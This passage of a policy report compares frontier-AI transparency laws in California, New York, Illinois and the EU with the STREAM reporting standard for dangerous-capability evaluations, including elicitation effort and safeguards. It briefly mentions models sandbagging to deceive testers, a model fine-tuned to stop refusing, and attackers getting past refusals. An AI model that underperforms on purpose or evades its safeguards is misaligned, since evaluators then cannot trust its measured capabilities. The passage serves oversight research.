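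The office is still very new. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the hire and Hochul's comment that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Section 1429 mentions reporting and publication, so a compulsory kill switch would probably need new legislation. Large developers will pay for the office through an assessment that the department divides among them, which should help it grow. But detailed rules on what reports must contain seem unlikely by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect.

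### Illinois and its two starting dates

Illinois kept California's wording for the framework, the seven items, the four summaries and the encouragement to follow best practices. It added a requirement that large developers provide the four summaries in a machine-readable format, meaning one that software can process, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A developer that uses a system card still has to do this, because the clause that accepts system cards covers only the information in the two lists, not its format.

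Machine-readable summaries would make it easier for researchers to collect reports from several companies and track changes between models. They would be much more useful if the act also specified which facts to include. As it stands, a company could publish a machine-readable file that lists biological risk only as "below threshold", which nobody could use to verify anything.

Transparency reports under the Illinois act are due from January 1, 2027. Section 99 makes that the effective date for every provision without a date of its own, and section 10(c), on transparency reports, has none. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks are due from the same day, when the ban on false statements also takes effect. Section 10(a), on frameworks, and section 10(d), on audits, each specify January 1, 2028. The text therefore supports Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level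 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which mentions only "certain obligations", including the audit, for 2028, and Wilson Sonsini, which puts most provisions in 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers to "many substantive compliance obligations beginning in 2028", and a developer that took this to mean that everything important starts then could miss a year of reports.

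Throughout 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarise assessments conducted under their frameworks, but will not yet require them to have frameworks. A company without one could argue that it has nothing to summarise. This gap should rarely matter in practice, because California already requires frameworks and New York will from January 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
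|---|---|---|---|
| Seven descriptive items and four summaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Format of the summaries | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Machine-readable |
| System card accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the format rule still applies |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Transparency reports start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
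| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

### What the earlier drafts contained

California's list was considerably longer in July 2025, two months before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the draft's requirements, and the amendments it was adding, in an analysis that month.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
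|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessments | The results, including results of tests of safeguards | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Assessments by contracted third parties | The same results | The extent of third parties' involvement |
| Conditions for outside testers | Time and extent of access, independence, and limits on what they could test or disclose | No specific item |
| Release of a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | The reasoning, the decision process and the limitations of the assessments | No specific item |
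| Danger thresholds | Disclosure in the report when a model exceeds one, with the safeguards adopted | General approach to thresholds, in the framework |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for a state office |

The July draft would have exposed more of the virology company's half-truth. The company would have had to publish the 71 percent if its protocol covered the helpful-only test. It would also have had to describe the outside specialists' access, which would have revealed that they reviewed a plan and not the model. But the item on limitations applied only if the release "would pose a catastrophic risk", so a company that concluded there was no such risk would not have had to explain the weaknesses of the tests behind that judgement. The draft also relied on the developer's own protocol, as the final law relies on the developer's framework, but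 it required the developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail".

An analysis from the California Legislature describes another draft, which would have required developers to publish a report describing their risk assessments and whether they had used third parties. That draft already had the $500 million revenue threshold, so lawmakers considered more than one combination of which developers to cover and how much detail to require.

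The legislature made the final cuts quickly. At the September 11 hearing, Bauer-Kahan explained that the bill had returned because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, and she allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, and noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The analysis is inconsistent about what the report must contain. One passage correctly lists "summaries", but another lists the results of any risk assessments and evaluations of the safeguards' effectiveness. The second passage is close to the wording for the July draft and describes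 a fuller report than the law requires.

When New York replaced the 2025 text, it also removed a clause on keeping test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Hochul had asked for more specificity, and the new text is more specific about a report's headings, but not about what a developer should write under them.

The provisions Illinois dropped before passing SB 315 mostly fell outside the evaluation report. They appeared in two bills that preceded the final version. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, combined a safety framework with plans for a public computing cluster. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, by Representative Daniel Didech, would have required a public safety and child protection plan from frontier developers and large chatbot providers, as well as audits of large frontier developers. Edly-Allen and Didech then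 became the lead sponsors of SB 315, which kept the audits but not the computing cluster or the child protection plan. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate adopted four amendments on May 21, 2026 and passed the bill 52–5 the same day. The House passed it 110–0 six days later. The wide margins suggest that legislators easily agreed on a short list of required contents, but they don't show whether a longer list would have failed.

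### The case for a short list and its critics

Supporters of minimal contents can argue first that detailed reporting is a burden, but this is a better argument for exempting small companies than for asking little of large ones. Detailed reporting takes up the time of the specialists who run the tests, and a small company has few of them. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that a revenue threshold was added to avoid over-burdening start-ups. Only large frontier developers have to provide the four summaries, and they have already run the tests. Adding the number of questions and the highest score to a system card would be very little extra work for them.

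Secrecy is a more serious concern, but all three laws already let developers redact information to protect public safety and trade secrets. The legislatures could also have followed the EU and required developers to send the full results to a regulator. The states have confidential channels for summaries of risks from internal use, but they do not require developers to send any state office a fuller version of the report on a released model. So although secrecy can explain why the public report is short, it does not explain why the states didn't also require a longer confidential one.

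The third argument is that the science of evaluation is immature. Critics of regulation quoted in the committee's analysis think the evidence on AI risks is too limited to justify it, and a legislature that chose particular tests in 2025 might have forced developers to keep running them long after they stopped being informative. Models have improved so quickly that this worry seems well founded. But the July draft mostly required developers to explain the tests they chose to run, rather than to run particular tests. If researchers do not agree on how to measure biological risk, a score means even less without a description of the method, so immature science is a reason to ask for more detail about methods and uncertainty.

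The best argument for a short list may be that a company required to publish every alarming result might run fewer tests. California partly avoids this problem, because a company can run tests outside its framework without having to publish the results. However, it creates a similar problem with the framework itself. A company must follow whatever it promises there, and each promised assessment adds to what it must summarise, so a company that writes a careful framework takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague one. Bauer-Kahan's view implies that publicity will counter this, since anyone can see that a framework is vague. That may work for companies whose customers care about safety, but it puts little pressure on the others.

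Critics can also cite the September analysis in which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and warned that differences in detail between model cards can create the false impression that some models are safer than others. SB 53 allows developers to meet their duties with those same model cards and does not make them more uniform. The committee also cited a comparison that experts convened by Newsom had drawn with tobacco companies that concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Under a law worded like SB 53, a tobacco company would have had to summarise its cancer research only if its own published policy had made that research part of its formal risk assessment.

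## What researchers say a complete report should contain

The state laws require summaries of test results without defining a summary, and the EU Code leaves words such as "relevant" and "detailed" open to interpretation. Researchers have tried to be more exact, and their fullest proposal for dangerous capability tests is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. Its 28 criteria specify what a reader needs to know to judge a test result, including several things that no law mentions.

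### How STREAM works

STREAM grew out of a checklist that one of its authors, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each expanded the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. To see whether different readers would reach similar conclusions, they had five people score two recent reports with a near-final version, then clarified the wording.

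Version 1 covers only benchmarks on chemistry and biology. It does not fully cover red-teaming or human uplift studies, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. The authors think they could extend it to cybersecurity and other subjects fairly easily. In October 2025, when version 1 was still the latest, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to score reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

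All the information has to be in one document. A developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for any human expert scores in the original paper unless it repeats them in its own report.

On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement, one point if it also contains all or most of a longer list of items, and otherwise nothing. The invented virology company would earn one point for stating that its test had 200 questions. It would earn half a point each for giving the model's score without explaining its choice of statistic and for giving the experts' score without a margin of error. It would get nothing for statistical uncertainty, the safeguards active during the test, or results under other conditions. Its total would be 2 points out of 6, with two of the three zeros given for omitting facts that would have exposed the half-truth.

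McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They included a half-point score only to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

### What the criteria prevent

The criteria on threat relevance require a developer to describe who might misuse the model and how, and to give an example question and answer, because even an impressive test can have little to do with the danger. The developer must also state which scores would show that the capability is present or absent. It must disclose whether it chose those scores before or after the test, since it could decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the result. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score is only weak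 evidence of danger and leads to more testing.

The criteria on test construction cover the number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers. Reed and colleagues illustrate why format matters with OpenAI's testing of o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59 percent, so the new model seemed no better at virology. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. Automated grading can also mislead, because graders sometimes recognise answers from their own model family and score them too highly.

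Three criteria cover elicitation: the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing time that testers used. Without these facts, a reader cannot tell a weak model from a restricted or hastily tested one.

For performance, the developer must report suitable statistics, usually the average and the highest score, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It must also report any major, safety-relevant variations of the test or state that it tried none. In STREAM's example, a model averages 47.3 percent under standard conditions and 63.7 percent with better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. Under this rule, the virology company would have to publish the 71 percent, lose the points, or falsely state that it had run no other version of the test. In an ordinary system card, it can leave the subject out.

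The baseline criteria cover the people whose scores the developer compares with the model's. A developer could make a model look harmless by recruiting only world-class specialists, or too dangerous by using tired, unpaid experts. STREAM therefore covers the experts' qualifications, recruitment, time, tools and incentives. If there is no human comparison, the developer must explain why and offer a different comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying only on earlier models, because each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while the series becomes dangerous.

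### Refutation, timing and dissent

The final group of criteria covers how the developer turned its results into a judgement about risk. The developer has to state its conclusion and explain how much each test contributed, which is similar to the justification the EU requires. The other four criteria in this group go beyond what the laws require.

One of them is about refutation. A developer that concludes its model is not dangerous must describe the results that would have led it to the opposite conclusion. In STREAM's example, the company would have moved its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five things had happened:

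- the model beat the average expert on two or more benchmarks
- it raised novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points
- testers got past its safeguards at least 40 percent of the time
- internal tests found a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios
- most of an expert panel thought a safe release needed stronger safeguards

The developer must also state whether it preregistered these conditions, meaning that it published them or gave them to a credible outside body before it had the results. Preregistration stops a developer from quietly moving the threshold. Without it, the virology company might see the score of 71 percent and decide that the danger begins at 80. If it had preregistered a threshold of 54, it could still raise the threshold, but it would have to acknowledge the change.

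Preregistration also limits a developer's freedom to choose among results. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the danger threshold, so that each run of a test has an even chance of scoring below it. If the developer runs the test five times and chooses afterwards which run counts, the chance of having at least one reassuring score to report is

1 − (1/2)^5 = 31/32, or about 97 percent.

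Measure 7.2 of the EU Code comes closest to this criterion because it requires a company to list the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. But the company can write that list after seeing every result. Some developers may resist preregistration because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and do not want to be bound by a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers publish an indicative set of worrying results that they can revise later. This seems a reasonable compromise, because readers can compare even a provisional threshold with the final decision.

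Another criterion is how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some past releases this was only hours or days. Readers may miss this haste in a polished report, because a table of scores doesn't show whether anyone had time to read the model's answers. A rough number of days is enough for full credit, so this is one of the easiest criteria to satisfy.

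Developers must also disclose notable uncertainties and disagreements, or state that there were none and explain how they would have handled them. In STREAM's example, three of eight safety team members dissent, and one of them wants a higher risk rating. At the virology company, testers might well have argued over whether to include the 71 percent result in the system card, and a reader who knew about the argument would know to ask about the result. However, managers who expect to publish disagreements may discourage staff from writing them down. Requiring developers to state that there were none helps somewhat, because a manager who hid a dispute would have to publish a false statement.

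The last of the four is a forecast of how much better the model might perform in three to six months as people find new ways to use it. If anyone can download the model, the developer must also forecast 12 to 24 months ahead. For full credit, the developer must also estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important risk threshold. This estimate is most useful when a model has scored just below a threshold. Measure 1.1 of the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires similar estimates, but in the company's safety framework rather than in the report on a particular model.

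### Details that are too dangerous to publish

Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for replacing hazardous details with a statement from an independent party that has seen them. The statement must be about the specific information left out. The virology company's outside specialists could not supply one for the helpful-only test because they had reviewed only a plan. Often the developer can instead black out part of the text. An example question with the pathogen's name removed still gives readers a good idea of how difficult the test was.

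This arrangement is weak because the developer decides what is too dangerous to publish and can choose who sees it. It also depends on outside bodies having enough time and expertise to check the material, and they may have neither when a release is days away.

Government institutes have reached a similar position. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, posted on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED) for an international network of these institutes, recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. It calls withholding sensitive details "selective disclosure", a much more favourable use of the term than usual. The post also gives a reason for secrecy unrelated to weapons: developers may train later models on published test questions, which makes the test useless. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example is much less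 risky than publishing a whole benchmark.

### STREAM compared with the laws

The table below compares STREAM with what the laws require in the reports themselves. It leaves out safety frameworks and records that a regulator has to request. The three states share a column because they require the same contents, and that column shows the duties of large frontier developers.

"Required" means that the text calls for the information directly. "Partly" means that the text calls for something related or less exact, or covers the point only with a general phrase, such as the EU duty to include "any information relevant to understanding" the results. Some of these ratings are close calls. The table merges STREAM's separate criteria for human and automated graders, so its 25 rows cover all 28 criteria.

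| STREAM criterion | EU Model Report | EU public summary | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | | |
| Capability and threat tested | Required | Partly | Partly |
| Scores that would show danger or its absence | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Example question and answer | Required | Absent | Absent |
| **Test construction** | | | |
| Number of questions | Partly | Absent | Absent |
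| Answer format and scoring | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Origin and checking of the answer key | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Who or what graded the answers | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Grading process | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Agreement between graders | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| **Elicitation** | | | |
| Model version tested | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguards active during the test | Required | Absent | Absent |
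| Elicitation methods | Required | Absent | Absent |
| **Performance** | | | |
| Main scores | Required | Partly | Partly |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Results under other conditions | Required | Absent | Absent |
| **Baselines** | | | |
| Who the human participants were | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Human scores | Required, where applicable | Absent | Absent |
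| Conditions for human participants | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Reason for having no human baseline | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Alternative comparison | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| **Interpretation** | | | |
| Conclusion, linked to the evidence | Required | Partly | Partly |
| Results that would refute it, and preregistration | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Forecast of performance | Partly | Absent | Absent |
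| Time to consider the results | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Disagreements | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The EU Model Report covers 23 of the 25 rows at least partly, and 11 of them in full. The two kinds of public document cover only three rows, each in part. STREAM is meant for public reports, but the EU Model Report, the only legal document that comes close to matching it, is confidential.

The EU's wording is stronger than STREAM in requiring developers to report "all results" relevant to systemic risk. STREAM grades the tests that appear in a report, and none of its criteria requires a list of every test the developer ran. The virology company would lose points for hiding the 71 percent, because that score came from a variation of a test it had reported. If the alarming result had come from an entirely different test, the company might have left it out with little effect on its score.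 It would have to describe other important evidence to earn full credit for its conclusion, but a reader who didn't know about the test could not mark the company down for omitting it. The EU duty covers both cases. A rule that combined the EU's coverage of every relevant test with STREAM's detail about each one would leave much less room for selective disclosure than either does alone.

### Other proposals

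McCaslin and colleagues built on earlier proposals. Foundation Model Transparency Reports, which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed in 2024, would include prompting methods, fine-tuning strategies and code, along with findings from inside and outside the company. Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues, describe the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' computing resources, their access to data and any independent review. An Audit Card could have shown that the virology company's specialists never saw a result. The checklist by Paskov, Byun and colleagues is mainly about running a test well, but it also covers preregistration, prompts, computing budgets and baselines.

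Anthropic's July 2025 transparency framework was a proposal for legislation and was much less detailed. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card summarising their tests, results and safeguards. The state laws ended up close to this model.

Work in 2026 has begun to fill the gaps in STREAM's scope. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards give separate scores, with confidence intervals, for people working alone, the model working alone and the two working together. For example, readers would learn more about misuse from seeing that novices score 20 percent alone and 60 percent with the model than from seeing the model's own score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers the same kind of study but avoids "uplift" as its main term, because the word implies an improvement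 that the evidence may not show.

NIST, the US standards institute, took comments until March 31, 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. In July it released draft templates for public documentation of models and datasets, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026). NIST plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. This could give regulators a common format to adopt, but international standards usually take years.

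A common template for several jurisdictions also looks feasible. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single standard for reports on internal use that would suit California, New York and the EU. A similar standard for evaluation reports would not require changes to the laws, since they all let developers include more than the minimum.

### Box-ticking and the burden of checklists

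One objection to checklists is that companies will learn to satisfy them without telling readers much, and ISED's post warns that overly rigid templates may encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues anticipated this and tried to write questions that a vague answer would not satisfy. For example, they ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than asking how a developer created a test.

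How complete a report appears depends heavily on how detailed the criteria are. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score company documents for completeness, and Anthropic was among the developers that scored about 80 percent. Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 applicable STREAM criteria for any one test, even counting those it met only partly. The two studies covered different documents and subjects, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a company can cover most of the expected headings and still leave out much of what an expert would need.

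STREAM also has a loophole because it requires some items only "where applicable". These include the number of questions the model refused, such as the virology company's 110. McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has wrongly skipped such an item, so the omission may not affect the score.

Checklists also take work to complete. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that forms filled in by hand duplicate the work of writing system cards, and that developers have rarely adopted them. They propose software that automatically collects published results and marks what is missing. Across more than 100,000 results, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test. The software can't recover results that a developer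 never published. McCaslin and colleagues instead made the form easier to fill in by providing a three-page template. When they wrote their own sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

### Good reports of bad tests

A developer could also follow STREAM perfectly while reporting a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues agree, and warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They aim to give outsiders enough information to recognise a bad test. Similarly, the EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines for health research, explains that these guidelines do not prescribe how researchers should design or conduct a study.

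This is a good reply as long as somebody competent reads the report and can act on it. In medicine, editors and reviewers do some of that work. CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for randomised clinical trials, has a companion for trial plans called SPIRIT, so a reviewer can compare what researchers promised to measure with what they reported. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, introduced at NeurIPS in 2019, spread because conferences made authors complete it. A developer publishes its own system card, and no editor can reject it. STREAM is therefore likely to work best if a regulator, an auditor or a large customer insists on it.

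Even a careful reader has to trust that the facts in a report are true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, objects that a transparency narrative "does not verify the underlying claims" and calls for standards that software can check and outsiders can score. STREAM meets part of this demand because outsiders can score a report against it, but they are scoring only what the developer wrote. Confirming that the virology company's model scored 31 percent would require the test records or access to the model.

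## Reporting how hard the developer tried to elicit capabilities

A capable model can get a low score if its developer does too little elicitation. The company that puts in the least effort will therefore tend to look the safest, which gives developers a reason not to try very hard. If reports described the effort behind each score, readers could discount the results of a hurried test.

### How the number of attempts changes a score

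Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 percent of its attempts, and the developer's safety framework treats a score of 20 percent as dangerous. If the developer gives the model one try, the expected score is 5 percent, a quarter of the threshold. If it allows ten independent tries and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

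The same model now scores twice the threshold. Four tries would give 18.5 percent and five would give 22.6 percent, so the fifth try determines whether the model counts as dangerous. A report that omits the number of tries leaves out a fact its conclusion depends on.

Readers cannot correct for the omission themselves. The calculation assumes that every try has the same 5 percent chance of success. But a model could average 5 percent on a test of 100 tasks by always solving the same five, and then ten tries per task would still give 5 percent. The developer has to run the extra tries to find out which case applies.

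How testers combine repeated attempts also matters. In OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), a model answered biology questions many times, and using its most common answer did not improve its scores. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is more realistic when an attacker can easily recognise success. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while somebody with ten laboratory protocols might spend weeks testing each. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much this feedback helps by letting models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they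 did not.

### What computing time, software and training can add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how computing time affects hacking ability. Its *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest tasks, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). AISI says the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation.

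AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with the larger budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the testers doubled the budget. If a score is still rising when testers stop increasing the budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

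The amount a developer spent is a poor guide to how well it tested a model, because better software can matter as much as a larger budget. In December 2025, the team behind a Princeton leaderboard published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, about a test in which models reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the team's standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, it scored 78 percent. That score rose to 95 percent after the team corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a cost of $87 for the run with Claude Code and more than $150 for each run that scored 42 percent.

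More effort does not always raise scores. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that Claude Code did no better than METR's usual scaffolds with the same model on METR's own tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the token budget added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, although they used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising the budget more than 600-fold added almost nothing. A developer that finds such a plateau has good evidence that a low score reflects the model rather than the budget, and it should want to publish that evidence.

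Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can also change the result. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, Wallace and colleagues trained a version to stop refusing and to use a web browser for biology. On one set of written biology questions, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human experts. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

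### What the EU Code requires of testers

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risk that testers miss some of a model's abilities, or that the model deceives the testers, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The Code suggests adjusting the computing time, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, improving the prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

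The appendix also requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the company's risk scenarios, and to test the model in the way the company expects customers to use it. For instance, a developer that plans to sell its model as part of a coding agent could not rely on tests of a chatbot without tools.

The effort this takes depends on which misusers the company has in mind. For model theft, the Code specifies an attacker equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it gives no such profile for misuse. The novices in a sample report by McCaslin and colleagues have about $15,000, while Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled adversary with a seven-figure budget for computing alone. Even $15,000 would pay for about 1,500 hacking attempts at AISI's average cost per attempt, so a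 company that allowed its model only one attempt would struggle to show that it had matched any serious attacker.

"State of the art" is also hard to enforce. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", so officials have little to compare a company's evaluations with.

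Testers need time and access to do this work, and Appendix 3.4 covers both. The company must give them:

- adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its chain of thought
- relevant information, such as the system prompt and earlier test results
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- adequate staff, and engineers who can find and fix software bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores
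- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The time should suit the risk and the novelty of the method, so a company could defend a shorter period when reusing a familiar test, but five days for a newly designed biology test would be much harder to justify. Appendix 3.4 applies to the full risk assessment before release, so companies may run lighter tests during development without following it.

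Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe this effort in its Model Report, so an official who reads that a team had five days could ask why.

However, a company might list its techniques without saying which evaluations it used them in. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found this problem in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, where OpenAI wrote only that it had used special training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant. If a company wrote its Model Report this way, the AI Office could not tell whether a low score came from a thorough test.

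### Whether a state-law summary can leave out elicitation

The list of required contents in California's law does not mention prompts, tools, attempts or computing budgets, and neither do the New York and Illinois versions.

Arguably, a fair summary of "results" has to include them anyway. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do, without the elicitation behind it, is only a claim about a testing configuration. A summary can leave out detail, but it should not change the meaning of what it summarises. In the hacking example, a developer that knew ten tries gave 40 percent could fairly write "the model solved 5 percent of tasks with one try at each", but not "the model can solve only 5 percent of tasks".

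A developer could reply that California's legislature dropped the July 2025 draft's requirement to describe testing procedures in specific detail. A court might read that change as a decision not to require methods in the report. That is probably the better reading when the developer reports only a score. The developer's position is much weaker if the developer also concludes that the model lacks a capability, because that conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit it. The separate ban on misleading statements might then apply.

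Reports could also cover elicitation because large developers must summarise the other steps they took to fulfil their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which a company promises fine-tuning or improved prompts and scaffolds, with resources based on those available to likely misusers. That company would have to summarise what it did to keep the promise. But the paper also notes that the framework lacks specifics, such as the computing power for fine-tuning, so even this company could keep its summary vague.

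### What an adequate disclosure would list

An adequate disclosure would include the elicitation details that STREAM already asks for, plus staff time and the testers' checks for refusals and software faults. The table below shows what a developer might write about an invented hacking test with 200 tasks.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether it is the released version, and which safeguards were active | Near-final, helpful-only version |
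| Prompts | How testers wrote and improved them | Four revisions after reading failed attempts |
| Tools | The scaffold and everything the model could use | The company's coding agent, with a terminal and web search |
| Attempts | How many, and how testers combined them | Ten per task; any success counts |
| Token budget | The limit, and whether scores were still rising | 50 million per attempt; the last doubling added 6 points |
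| Fine-tuning | The type of training data and the computing power | None for this test |
| Staff time | How many people worked on the test, and for how long | Three people for 12 business days |
| Refusals and faults | How many failures testers checked, and what they found | 300 failed attempts read; 4 refusals and 9 software faults, all fixed and rerun |

A reader would learn several things from these few lines that the final score alone would not show. The score was still rising when the testers stopped, so the model's true ability is probably higher. Nobody tried fine-tuning, and the team had little more than half of the Code's 20 days. But the testers gave the model good tools and looked carefully for faults.

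The developer should provide these details for each important test. McFadyen and colleagues go further by recommending that developers report scores across a range of computing budgets, which would let readers see whether a score had levelled off. At the least, a developer could report the score at half the budget alongside the final one. It should also state which misusers' resources it was trying to match, because a budget larger than a lone novice would have may be far smaller than a criminal group's.

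Developers could report most of this with little extra work. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for automated evaluations, treats elicitation experiments, tracking results and debugging as ordinary parts of running a test, so a developer that followed it would already have most of the facts in the table.

### Trade secrets and recipes for misuse

The entries in the table would not let a competitor copy a developer's prompts, scaffolds or training methods. Developers can object that these are valuable, and the gap between 42 and 78 percent on CORE-Bench suggests they are right, since a competitor would want software that nearly doubled a model's score. But a developer can name the kind of tool it used without publishing the code, and can state how often it revised a prompt without printing the prompt. The number of attempts, the token limit and the staff time have little commercial value.

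The risk of helping misusers is more serious, because an account of how testers got the most out of a model could also guide an attacker. Wallace and colleagues considered this before publishing their work on gpt-oss. They described the kinds of training they had used, named many of the datasets and gave the assumed budget, but did not release the modified model. They judged that the risk from such high-level details did not outweigh the benefits of openness.

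Their example shows that a developer can disclose a good deal about some models, but not necessarily about all of them. The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3 on nearly all the company's biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. If a model were close to providing real help with a weapon, even a general description of the elicitation methods could be dangerous. For instance, a report that one cheap tool had doubled the model's score on a weapons test would show attackers where to start.

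In that case the developer could tell the public that additional tools had doubled the score, and identify the tools only to a regulator. In the EU, it could do this in the confidential Model Report. The three states require no equivalent report, so officials there might never learn of a detail that the developer left out of the public document.

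## Reporting results with and without safeguards

A test measures only the version of the model that testers ran, however hard the developer works at elicitation. Testing without safeguards measures what the model could do if those safeguards failed, while testing with them measures what users can get from the model as released. A report that gives only one of these results can mislead readers, even if the number is correct.

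### One model with three scores

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 harmful tasks. The helpful-only version solves 70 of them. The released version refuses 90 and solves 7 of the other 10, so it has the same 70 percent success rate on the tasks it attempts. An attacker then finds a way around half of the refusals. The model now attempts 45 more tasks and solves

(10 + 45) × 0.7 = 38.5, or about 38 tasks.

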